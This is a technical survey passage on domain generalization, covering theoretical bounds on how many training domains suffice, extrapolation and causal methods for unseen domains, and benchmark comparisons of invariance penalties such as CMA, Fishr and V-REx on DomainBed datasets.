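Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, answer this question for classification with two labels. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some classifier in the class $\mathcal H$ has moderately low error in every domain. The developer chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the source domains.

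The answer depends on how freely errors can vary between domains. Choose an error threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, and a margin $s$. A set of domains is *shattered* if, however we divide it into two groups, some classifier in $\mathcal H$ has an error below $\tau-s$ throughout the first group and above $\tau$ throughout the second. The *domain shattering dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If some classifier has an error slightly below $\tau-s$ in every domain, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of domains in which the chosen classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

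$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2K+\log(1/\delta)}{K}\right).$$

The proof treats each domain as an example. A classifier labels a domain "good" if its error there is below $\tau-s$ and "bad" if its error there is above $\tau$. Domains in between get no label, and the bound follows from a recent extension of VC theory to such partial labels. The argument is sound, and it controls the error itself, which the theorem of Parulekar and colleagues does not.

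In the cow example with only the shape and background classifiers, $d=1$, because shattering two domains takes four classifiers. The worst-case rule selects the shape classifier as soon as the sources include one beach domain, while ERM selects the background classifier until beaches make up about 18% of the data.

For larger classes, Dwork and colleagues prove that $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/s)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, and that some families of domains reach this limit. A linear head on 512 features has $v=513$, so the guarantee may require thousands of domains. If the domains are all similar, $d$ is at most 1 however complex the class. But $d$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute, so a developer may not know which case applies. No algorithm can do much better in general, because Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to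 logarithmic factors, though for a slightly larger family of domains and a slightly stricter threshold.

To estimate every classifier's error within $\epsilon$ in all $K$ domains, the developer also needs on the order of $(v+\log(K/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples per domain, a number that barely changes with $K$. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, states a different rule, in which the number needed per domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum.

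That rule rests on a mistaken step in a proof. Choosing the best classifier separately for each domain always gives an average training loss at least as low as that of the best single classifier for the pooled data, but the proof uses the reverse inequality. The resulting theorem fails in a simple case. Let the input be 0 or 1, and let the label equal the input in half the domains and be the opposite in the other half. Every classifier then has an average error of 50%, while the best classifier for each domain makes no errors. According to the theorem, this gap should vanish as the samples grow. Zheng's other bounds use the same step, so they do not support the sample-size rule either.

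### Benchmarks with three or four domains

If a predictor chosen in advance succeeds in all $K$ source domains, then with 95% confidence the share of domains in which it fails is at most $1-0.05^{1/K}$. PACS has four domains, so testing on one leaves $K=3$ for training. The coloured digits have two source domains, so $K=2$.

| Source domains | Share of domains in which the predictor may still fail |
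|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A predictor that succeeds in all three of its source domains could still fail in most other domains. A million more photographs from the same three domains would not rule this out. A developer who uses the source domains to choose among many predictors needs more domains to reach the same confidence than one who tests a single predictor.

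A developer could create more domains by splitting a dataset, for example by patients' age. Parulekar and colleagues mention such splits as one setting for their theory. If the splits are drawn at random from a set of possible splits, the guarantee covers further splits drawn from that set. It does not cover a new hospital, because all the splits use data from the same hospital.

It is also unclear what distribution the PACS domains represent, because the dataset's creators chose the four visual styles deliberately and there is no obvious population of styles to sample from. The assumption of random draws is easier to defend for wildlife cameras, an example used by Eastwood and colleagues. Each camera is a domain, a survey may use hundreds of them, and a new camera in the same region is plausibly another draw from the same distribution.

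## What if the unseen domain lies beyond the training domains?

Random sampling limits the share of future domains in which a predictor fails, but not how badly it fails there. To bound the risk in a particular domain outside the convex hull of the sources, the developer has to assume something about how that domain differs from them, such as the size and direction of the shift, or which parts of the data-generating process have changed.

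### Negative mixture weights

The smallest step beyond mixtures is to keep weights that sum to one but let them fall below zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes to minimise the worst risk over all combinations whose weights are at least $-\alpha$:

$$\max_{\sum_i\lambda_i=1,\ \lambda_i\ge-\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^K\lambda_iL_i(h)=(1+K\alpha)\max_iL_i(h)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^KL_i(h).$$

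The maximum puts weight $-\alpha$ on every domain except the worst, which gets the remaining weight. At $\alpha=0$, the maximum equals the worst source risk. With two domains, it equals the worst source risk plus $\alpha$ times the gap between the two risks, so a large $\alpha$ forces the risks to be nearly equal. V-REx replaces the gap with the variance, which Krueger and colleagues found more stable in training.

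The coloured digits show how this can reach a distant target. The two sources differ only in how often colour disagrees with the label (10% and 20% of images), so weighting them by −7 and 8 gives exactly the target domain, where the disagreement rate is $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$. A classifier that uses only colour has source errors of 10% and 20%, so at $\alpha=7$ the objective is $0.2+7\times0.1=0.9$, its true error in the target. A classifier that uses only shape has an error of 25% in every domain, so it has the lower objective once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. In training, minimising the worst source risk gave a target accuracy of 22.3%, compared with 66.1% for the extrapolated objective and 68.7% for V-REx, though with settings that earlier work had tuned on the target.

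Not every weighted combination of training domains is a possible domain. For example, weights of −9 and 10 would make colour disagree with the label in 110% of images. For photographs and sketches, which share no images, any negative weight gives some images a negative probability. In such cases, the objective only penalises unequal risks, and its value is not the risk in any possible domain.

Large weights also magnify sampling error. With 25,000 images per source and an error rate of 25%, each source's estimated error rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Combining two such estimates with weights of −7 and 8 raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

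Near-equal risks thus replace exact invariance. The developer must choose $\alpha$ in advance and have reason to think that the target differs from the sources in the same way that the sources differ from one another.

### The difficulty of extrapolation

Rosenfeld and colleagues compare mixtures with these extrapolated combinations in a repeated game. In each round $t$, the player chooses a head $\theta_t$, and an adversary then chooses weights on the source risks, which give a combined risk $f_t$. After $T$ rounds, the player's *regret* is

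$$\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\theta),$$

the total loss beyond that of the best fixed head in hindsight.

If the adversary can choose only mixtures, and all source curvatures lie between $\nu$ and $B$, the adversary can force a regret of at least

$$\frac{g^2\,\nu}{16B^2}\log T.$$

Here $g$ is the largest gradient norm over all mixtures, minimised over heads. A mixture's gradient is an average of source gradients, so its norm never exceeds the largest source gradient norm, and $g$ is therefore the same constant that defines approximate invariance. If $g=0$, the player has no regret when it always chooses the shared optimum. Otherwise regret grows with $\log T$, and ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves this rate.

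With negative weights allowed, an adversary who sees each choice can make the regret of any method grow in proportion to $T$. If the adversary instead fixes the whole sequence in advance, keeping regret below that rate is NP-hard. Given a subroutine that minimises non-convex functions, ERM with random noise added to its objective has regret of order $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible order. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 100 rounds is about 0.05 for mixtures and 0.1 for extrapolation, so extrapolation increases regret moderately but makes the computation much harder.

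These hardness results rely on combinations of risks that do not correspond to real domains, so they show that reweighting risks is hard, but not that real domains outside the hull are hard. For $\alpha=1$, one proof combines the risks $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4+\frac12\theta^2$ with weights 2 and −1. The combined risk, $1.5\,\theta^2-\theta^4$, is −10 at $\theta=2$, although neither source risk can be negative. The game assumes that the loss on each example is strongly convex in the head. The risk on any genuine distribution is an average of such losses, so it is also strongly convex, and ERM keeps its logarithmic regret if the gradients are bounded.

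ERM's optimality in this game also does not mean that it will do well in the next domain. The player retrains after every round, which a developer who deploys a model only once cannot do. On the coloured digits, ERM would fail in the first domain with reversed colours and start to adapt only afterwards.

### Shifts of bounded strength

A causal model can describe real domains outside the hull directly. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use the linear model

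$$X=A_i+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta\cdot X+\xi .$$

The shift $A_i$ varies by domain and is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$. A hidden cause may make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated, but their joint distribution is the same in every domain, and so is $\beta$. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X$ can therefore change, so exact invariance may fail. The assumptions that replace it are a stable mechanism for $Y$ and a bound on the shift, $\mathbb E[AA^\top]\preceq M$, so the average squared shift along any unit vector $u$ is at most $u^\top M u$.

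If we knew $\beta$ and the noise covariances, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk would have weights

$$\beta+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi},$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$ and $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ contains its covariances with $\xi$. For one input, suppose $\beta=1$, both noise variances are 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Ordinary least squares without shifts gives a weight of 1.5. The table shows how the best weight moves towards the causal one as the limit $M$ rises.

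| Limit on the squared shift | Best weight | Its worst risk | Worst risk of weight 1.5 | Worst risk of causal weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 1 |

The causal weight is best only for unlimited shifts. For small ones, the correlation due to the hidden cause is worth using.

The developer must learn these weights from the sources, which is possible only for some targets. If one source has inputs shifted by a vector $\mu$ relative to another, its mean outcome differs by $\beta\cdot\mu$, so the developer can learn the effect of $X$ along $\mu$. Along directions in which no source shifts, the developer sees only a correlation, which any mixture of direct effect and hidden cause could have produced.

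Anchor regression, an earlier method from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by allowing only shifts in directions seen in the sources. With discrete domains, the limit on these shifts is $M=\gamma\sum_iw_i\mu_i\mu_i^\top$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean shift in source $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the data. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives least squares on the pooled data, and a larger $\gamma$ protects against larger shifts in the same directions. The sources determine this predictor even when they do not determine all of $\beta$.

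Kostin and colleagues add shifts in new directions, with a squared size of up to $\gamma'$. Many values of $\beta$ now fit the source data equally well but imply different target risks, so the robust risk is only *partially identified*. They therefore take the worst case over all these values too. This requires a limit on the size of $\beta$, since otherwise the worst case is infinite. Let $k$ be the largest size that the undetermined part of $\beta$ can have under this limit. The new directions then add

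$$\gamma'\,\big(k+\|b_{\text{new}}\|\big)^2$$

to the worst-case risk, where $b_{\text{new}}$ is the part of the predictor's weights that lies in those directions.

Suppose one input has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the others, and has not been shifted by any source. Its least-squares weight is 0.5 and its true effect lies between −1 and 1, so $k=1$. A weight $b$ on this input adds $\gamma'(1+|b|)^2+(b-0.5)^2$ to the lowest risk attainable without the new shift. Anchor regression keeps the weight at 0.5 whatever its $\gamma$.

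| Squared size $\gamma'$ of the new shift | Best weight | Added risk at best weight | Added risk under anchor regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.25 | 9.00 |

Once $\gamma'$ reaches 0.5, ignoring the input is best, because the input's effect could have either sign. Even then, the worst-case risk grows as $k^2\gamma'$. No algorithm can avoid this, because the shift changes the outcome through an effect that the source data do not reveal.

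Gene-expression data gave similar results. Kostin and colleagues predicted each of 28 genes from three others, using unperturbed cells and cells with one of the three predictor genes knocked out. Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test data contained only the same knockout, but it did worse than least squares when the test data also included knockouts of the other predictor genes. The method that allowed for new directions did better than both, and its lead grew with the share of new knockouts.

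The model does not allow interventions on the outcome or on hidden causes. It therefore does not cover the domain in the running example where a hidden cause has mean 4 and the rule $C_2+0.05$ failed.

Sometimes a developer has direct evidence of which feature directions are unstable, such as photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to estimate the unstable directions in a set of fixed features, then removes those directions before training. It assumes that the label has the same distribution in every domain given the remaining features. If the unstable features shift by at most $\rho$ (as a root mean square in any direction), the shift adds at most $\rho\,\|w_U\|$ to the logistic loss, where $w_U$ is the part of the head's weights that still lies in the true unstable directions. For $\rho=10$ and $\|w_U\|=0.01$,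 that is 0.1. A change in the distribution of the stable features can add more. The pairs have to cover every relevant kind of variation, since pairs that differ only in background give no information about the effects of lighting.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

A developer may know which mechanisms can change but not by how much. Jalaldoust and colleagues encode this knowledge in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between a source and the target. Every unmarked mechanism must be the same in both. Their *partial transportability* bound is the highest target risk among all causal models that fit the diagram and reproduce the source data. The bound is tight because one of these models attains it.

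For discrete variables, the search has a finite form. If a binary $X$ affects a binary $Y$, there are four functions from $X$ to $Y$: always 0, always 1, copy $X$, and reverse $X$. A hidden variable can select among them, so every possible model, including those with hidden confounding, can be described by eight probabilities, one for each pair of a value of $X$ and a function. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and domains that share a mechanism use the same network for it.

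Of the three classifiers in the earlier example, the one with the lowest source errors has the highest worst-case error in the target. Ten binary causes and a noise term determine $Y$. A variable $W$ usually copies the noise term, and $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. Only the mechanisms of the causes and of $W$ may change. The first classifier, which has the lowest source errors, uses the causes and $W$, so it is always wrong if $W$ is always the opposite of the noise term in the target. The causal classifier has an error of 20% in every possible target. The third outputs $Z$ as its prediction, which can be wrong only when $Z$ copies $W$, so its error can approach 10% but not exceed it.

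The neural search gave lower values, about 90% for the first classifier and 5% for the third. Gradient-based search may stop before it finds the worst model, so its result can understate the true bound. A developer who needs a guarantee has to solve the optimisation exactly or find an upper limit another way.

For the coloured digits, only the colour mechanism can change under the diagram. The search found worst-case errors of 95% for ERM, 90% for a method that minimises the worst source risk and 65% for IRM. Jalaldoust and colleagues also train a classifier by repeatedly generating the worst domain for its current version and adding that domain's data to the training set. This reduced the worst-case error to 25%, the lowest possible.

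In this task the bound has a simple form. Any classifier's error is a linear function of the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, so the errors at 10% and 20% determine the error at every other rate. The error at 100% is 9 times the error at 20% minus 8 times the error at 10%. The diagram therefore determines the range of extrapolation, which the developer had to choose when using $\alpha$. The diagram is known here because the coloured digits are synthetic. For photographs from a new hospital, a developer would have to justify the diagram from knowledge of scanners and patients, and could not learn from source data which mechanisms will change there.

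### When invariant prediction does worse

Zuo and Wang examine when unstable features are worth keeping. They add an observed variable $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$ to the running example, where $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$ and $C_1$ is hidden. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. $X$ does not cause $Y$, but it is a *proxy* for the hidden cause. Least squares on unshifted data gives the predictor $1.5\,C_2+0.5X$, whereas the causal rule is $C_2$.

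| Domain | Risk of $C_2$ | Risk of $1.5\,C_2+0.5X$ | Risk of predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Hidden cause has mean 4 | 18 | 5.5 | 19 |
| Extra noise of variance 16 in $X$ | 2 | 5.5 | 3 |

When the hidden cause shifts, the proxy shifts with it and corrects part of the error, but the causal rule is better if the proxy itself becomes noisy. If the source domains include shifts in the hidden cause, no set of observed variables is invariant. A method that requires exact invariance then falls back on a constant prediction, which is worse than $C_2$ in all three domains.

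For these two predictors, using $C_2$ alone is better exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)-\mathrm{Var}(C_2)>4+3m^2,$$

where $m$ is the mean of the hidden cause. The difference in variance is 2 in the first two domains and 18 in the third. The developer can calculate it from unlabelled target data. Zuo and Wang's method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, learns such a rule from many source domains. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of variables on the pooled data, then learns which to use from summaries of the unlabelled inputs. Because it needs a batch of inputs from the target, it belongs to domain adaptation in the strict sense.

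Here a reliable link between the inputs' distribution and the best choice of variables takes the place of invariance. That link can fail, as when extra noise of variance 16 in the hidden cause changes the distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ in exactly the same way as extra noise in $X$ does. The risk with the proxy is 5.5 in both cases, but the risk without it is 18 when the extra noise is in the hidden cause and 2 when it is in $X$. No rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases, so the developer must know which kind of shift to expect.

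The method also has a guarantee for domains drawn at random. This guarantee compares the learned selector with the best selector in its class. One term of the bound is $2B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $m$ is now the number of source domains and $B$ is the largest possible loss. At 95% confidence, this term alone is $0.55B$ for 20 domains and $0.09B$ for 730.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, treating each of 730 days as a domain and predicting a transformed rental count from the weather. Its mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares and 47.4 for invariant causal prediction, which found no invariant set of variables and predicted a constant. A fully adaptive model, whose coefficients all varied with the day's weather summary, had a lower error of 30.4. But a model this flexible can do badly when the new domain lies outside the range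 of the training domains. On income data with US states as domains and a fixed summary of the inputs, the fully adaptive model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.89 for covariate selection and 0.78 for least squares.

### A changing mechanism for the label

Almost all the causal guarantees so far require the mechanism that produces $Y$ to stay fixed. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, let it change. They divide the conditional distribution of the label into two parts:

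$$P_i(Y=y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_i(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain, and the developer learns it from labelled source data. The function $\psi_i$ varies by domain but does not involve the label, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled target data.

For example, suppose a disease raises a blood marker, and at age 60 the marker averages 10 in ill patients and 4 in healthy ones at every hospital. The share of 60-year-olds who are ill may differ freely between hospitals. If the marker averages 5.5 among all 60-year-olds at a new hospital, the share $p$ satisfies $10p+4(1-p)=5.5$, so $p=25\%$. Here $\psi$ is the average of 5.5, and $\rho$ is the calculation that turns it into a probability. Repeating this for every age gives a classifier based on age, without a single label from the new hospital. (It uses the marker only through these averages and ignores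 each patient's own value.)

The method needs at least one variable that the label affects through a stable mechanism and whose average differs between the classes. With $L$ classes, the exact version needs $L-1$ such variables. The developer doesn't need to know which variables qualify, because the algorithm searches for them by checking stability across the sources. But their mechanisms must also remain stable in the target, and the developer cannot confirm this from unlabelled data.

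Goddard and Xiang leave approximate invariance to future work, but with two classes the effect of a small violation is easy to calculate. If each class average in the target differs from its source value by at most $d$, the estimated probability is off by at most $d$ divided by the difference between the class averages. In the example, an error of 0.3 in both averages changes the estimate by five percentage points. If the averages were 1 apart, the same error would change it by 30 points.

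Goddard and Xiang ran two-class simulations in which the coefficients on the label's causes were positive in the source domains and negative in the target domain. Their classifier was right about 95% of the time, while an ordinary neural network was right about 45% of the time.

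## Do experiments bear the theory out?

Most published experiments test whether a penalty on gradient or curvature differences raises accuracy in an unseen domain, but not whether the bound on the transfer measure explains the gain. The penalty could also help for reasons unrelated to the bound, for instance by stopping the head from overfitting the source data.

### Frozen features

Chen and colleagues first tested closed-form moment alignment (CMA), which penalises differences in gradients and Hessians, on fixed features from three datasets with known spurious correlations. Waterbirds places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair in portraits of celebrities, and blond men are rare. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading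 sign of contradiction. The domains are the two backgrounds, the two genders, and the presence or absence of negation words. Each combination of label and domain forms a group, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The image features came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the text features from the language model BERT. An algorithm called Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery then reduced them to 100 dimensions. If the data satisfy the algorithm's assumptions, the resulting features have an invariant optimal predictor. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over five runs.

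| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.58 ± 0.20 | 72.22 ± 0.39 | 68.82 ± 0.64 |
| CORAL | 84.85 ± 0.22 | 73.00 ± 0.22 | 68.71 ± 0.52 |
| Fishr | 86.08 ± 0.10 | 69.63 ± 1.20 | 71.55 ± 1.20 |
| HGP | 86.48 ± 0.12 | 71.68 ± 0.18 | 69.35 ± 0.68 |
| CMA | 86.16 ± 0.29 | 74.16 ± 0.10 | 69.72 ± 0.66 |

CMA beats ERM by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CelebA, both more than four times the standard error of the difference. It also leads by 0.9 points on MultiNLI, but that is only about one standard error. On CelebA, average accuracy is 0.9 points lower with CMA than with ERM, and 4.8 points lower with Fishr. A different method comes first on each dataset, so computing the Hessian exactly has no consistent advantage over approximating it.

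The results also depend on tuning. Chen and colleagues chose the penalty weights by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labelled examples of every group. The best ratio of Hessian weight to gradient weight ranged from 100 on Waterbirds to 0.0002 on MultiNLI, so a developer would have been unlikely to guess it.

The theorem does not quite cover worst-group accuracy, which is measured on a single group, such as water birds on land. Both Waterbirds domains contain both kinds of bird, and so does every mixture of them, so a target consisting only of water birds on land is outside their convex hull.

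### Fine-tuned networks

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained whole networks, without any step to make invariance hold. They used five datasets from DomainBed, a suite of image datasets with common rules for training and tuning: PACS, the coloured digits (ColoredMNIST), RotatedMNIST (digits at six angles), VLCS (four photograph collections) and TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from four locations). They held out each domain in turn, fine-tuned a small vision transformer on the others and averaged the accuracy on the held-out domains.

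Each method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the penalty weights. The main results use *target validation*, in which the experimenters kept the settings that did best for each method on held-out data from the target domain. An appendix repeats the comparison with *source validation*, which uses only held-out data from the source domains.

| Dataset | ERM, target validation | CMA, target validation | Gain | ERM, source validation | CMA, source validation | Gain |
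|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54.5 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 51.7 | 51.4 | −0.3 |
| RotatedMNIST | 97.8 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 77.4 | 0.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 0.7 |
| PACS | 80.2 | 81.6 | 1.4 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 36.5 | 38.4 | 1.9 | 34.5 | 34.0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 69.2 | 71.5 | 2.3 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 0.2 |

Fishr averages 71.2% with target validation and 68.6% with source validation, while CORAL averages 68.7% and 67.0%. With target validation, about two thirds of CMA's gain over ERM comes from ColoredMNIST, and the gain on the other four datasets averages one point. With source validation, CMA's gain on ColoredMNIST disappears and Fishr has the highest average.

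Researchers disagree about whether to validate on target data. Chen and colleagues argue that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least some target data, and that settings chosen on source data cannot be expected to suit a different distribution. Hemati and colleagues consider target validation invalid as a benchmark. It uses data that the problem defines as unavailable, and it favours methods with more settings to tune. CMA has two penalty weights and a starting time for the penalties, none of which ERM has. A developer who has labelled target data could also train on it, so the fair comparison would then be with ERM trained on both the source data and those labelled target data.

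The same pattern appears with gradient matching alone. With target validation, the Pareto-optimal method of Do and colleagues averaged 71.7% accuracy on seven DomainBed datasets, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. Among the variants of their method that they report with both kinds of validation, the best under source validation averaged 66.9%, and the same variant averaged 70.5% under target validation. On ColoredMNIST, its accuracy was 51.4% with source validation and 64.7% with target validation.

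Hemati and colleagues compared three selection rules on VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four visual styles) and DomainNet (a larger collection of the same kind). One rule holds out a whole source domain for validation, which imitates an unseen domain without using the target domain.

| Validation data | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Fishr | Hutchinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole source domain | 66.6 | 63.9 | 67.7 | – | 68.5 |
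| Part of every source domain | 67.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Target domain | 68.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 68.6 |

Hutchinson's method comes first under one rule and ties with ERM under another. IRM trails ERM under all three.

### The coloured digits

In the three ColoredMNIST domains, colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% and 90% of images. When the 90% domain is the target and target validation is allowed, ERM scores 25.0%, Fishr 38.5% and CMA 44.3%, all worse than guessing. With source validation, all the methods score about 10%, because a model that uses colour does well on the validation data.

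The 20% domain is an exact mixture of the other two, with weights of 87.5% on the 10% domain and 12.5% on the 90% domain. Of the 21 held-out domains in the five datasets, it is the only one that is a mixture of its sources by construction. With target validation, CMA scores 72.2% there and ERM scores 70.5%. With source validation, the scores are 72.8% and 72.9%. The 19-point gain in the 90% domain therefore comes from a target outside the convex hull, where the theorem gives no guarantee. In the 20% domain, where the theorem applies, the gain is at most 1.7 points.

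V-REx penalises differences in raw risk, which do not appear in the gradient and curvature bound. It averaged 66.1% on ColoredMNIST with target validation, higher than CMA's 62.5%, though with a standard error of 4.6.

### Does matching curvature help?

Hemati and colleagues also tested their methods in the original setting for the coloured digits, where only the 90% domain is the target. They used the penalty settings that earlier work had found for IRM, in which the weight jumps from 1 to about 91,000 at step 190 of 501. They then made a harder version in which the label proportions differ too, with 95% of one domain's images in one class and 5% in the other.

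| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy with label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 14.3 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| Fishr | 71.0 | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| HGP | 71.0 | 69.4 | 30.0 |
| Hutchinson | 61.7 | 74.0 | 47.7 |

Hutchinson's 74.0% in the target domain is close to the 75% of the best classifier based on shape, but the network has learned to use colour in reverse, which happens to help in this target. A classifier based on shape alone would do equally well in the source and target domains, whereas this one does 12 points better in the target. In each domain, accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label and on those whose colour disagrees. Solving for the two gives about 59% and 76% respectively. In a new domain where colour always agreed with the label, the network would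 therefore score only about 59%.

On the coloured digits, gradient matching alone scored 69.3% and diagonal Hessian matching alone scored 9.8%. This fits the bound, in which curvature matters mainly once the domains nearly share a best head. Hemati and colleagues suggest another reason, that a penalty weight found for IRM may not suit the Hessian penalty. On PACS, with sketches as the target, Hessian matching did better than gradient matching, with 79.4% against 77.0%, and using both scored 81.4%.

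On CelebA, Chen and colleagues switched on the gradient and Hessian penalties together near step 4,000, and the Hessian penalty fell sharply as worst-group accuracy rose. Hemati and colleagues saw the same on the coloured digits at step 190. These training curves appear to show that reducing curvature helps, but they cannot show which penalty raised accuracy, because both took effect at the same moment. On CelebA, the gradient penalty also had a much larger weight, 5,000 against 100 for the Hessian penalty. A run with the gradient penalty alone would help to separate their effects.

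### Computing costs

On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, Chen and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds per training step for ERM, 0.66 for Fishr, 0.85 for the memory-saving version of CMA and 7.84 for Hutchinson's method. On PACS, ERM used 6.9 gigabytes of memory, Fishr 14.1 and the two versions of CMA 13.6 and 14.8. The memory-saving version of CMA thus took about twice as long per step as ERM on OfficeHome, and both versions used about twice as much memory as ERM on PACS, which is close to what Fishr used.

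On coloured digits, Hutchinson's method took about four times as long as ERM in tests by Hemati and colleagues but 150 times as long in tests by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that the time it takes depends heavily on the implementation.

Tuning a penalty can take more compute than applying it, and each additional penalty weight enlarges the space of settings to search. The DomainBed comparison took 1,260 training runs and about ten days on four graphics cards, even with only five settings per method instead of the recommended 20.

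### Large pretrained models

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed and found that carefully tuned ERM is competitive with domain generalisation methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* credits DomainBed with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses source validation on five datasets.

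Some methods now have a modest lead over ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* lists averages on PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, using source validation and a ResNet-50: 60.8% for Fishr, 59.8% for ERM, 58.1% for CORAL and 52.2% for IRM. Plain ERM with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, reaches 61.9%, so changing the network helped more than adding Fishr's penalty.

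In the same table, ERM with DeiT-S scores 86.2% on PACS and 42.0% on TerraIncognita, compared with 79.5% and 34.5% for the small transformer in the CMA experiments. These gaps of around seven points are much larger than any gain from CMA on these datasets, and may be due to differences in pretraining and training settings.

Methods that do not enforce invariance also do well. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining the predictions or averaging the weights of several trained networks beats ERM but requires training every network. The paper calls CORAL the strongest method based on invariance.

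PACS leaves little room for improvement with the largest pretrained models. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear head trained with ERM on features from a large CLIP model scores 98.6%, matching the best specialised method in the comparison. Adding information about the domain at test time does not change that score, but it raises accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% on features from a small pretrained DINOv2 model.

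*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports similar results for a much smaller network, ResNet-18. With photographs as the PACS target and the whole network fine-tuned, ERM scores 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the paper's method 95.0%. The choice of objective matters little when pretraining has already covered data like the target. With the pretrained layers frozen, the paper's method has the best average on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, with gains of at least two points on each.

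*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural photographs and found that it did much worse on drawings and other renditions. The paper concludes that ordinary CLIP succeeds on these images because its training data contained many like them. If so, sketches are not an unseen domain for ordinary CLIP once all its training data is counted.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured the effect image by image. Before fine-tuning, they scored how closely CLIP's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label. After fine-tuning on the source domains, accuracy was nearly perfect on closely matched images and close to zero on very poorly matched ones. They used these scores to split five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images. On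 the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain. Every method they tested did poorly on the rest, where a leading recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones.

An average over a whole dataset can hide the images on which generalisation is still hard. Strong pretraining does not remove the problem of spurious correlations. On CLIP features, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only about 85%.

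### Does the bound explain the gains?

The bound can't explain CMA's gains over ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA in the frozen-feature experiments. The transfer measure depends on the features and the set of near-optimal heads, not on which head training selects. CMA changes the selected head but not the features, so the bound is the same for CMA and ERM. Exact invariance wouldn't explain the gains either, because the shared optimal head would then minimise every source risk and therefore their average, so ERM would also find it given enough data. The gains must come from something else, such as finite samples, imperfect invariance or the way training proceeds.

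In fine-tuning, penalties can change the features and so reduce the bound. Chen and colleagues tracked how much the first and second moments of the features differed between the VLCS domains. CMA reduced these differences more than Fishr did, and ERM did not align them. Yet CMA's closer alignment brought no measurable advantage over Fishr. With target validation, CMA scored 77.4% on VLCS, Fishr 77.5% and ERM 76.9%.

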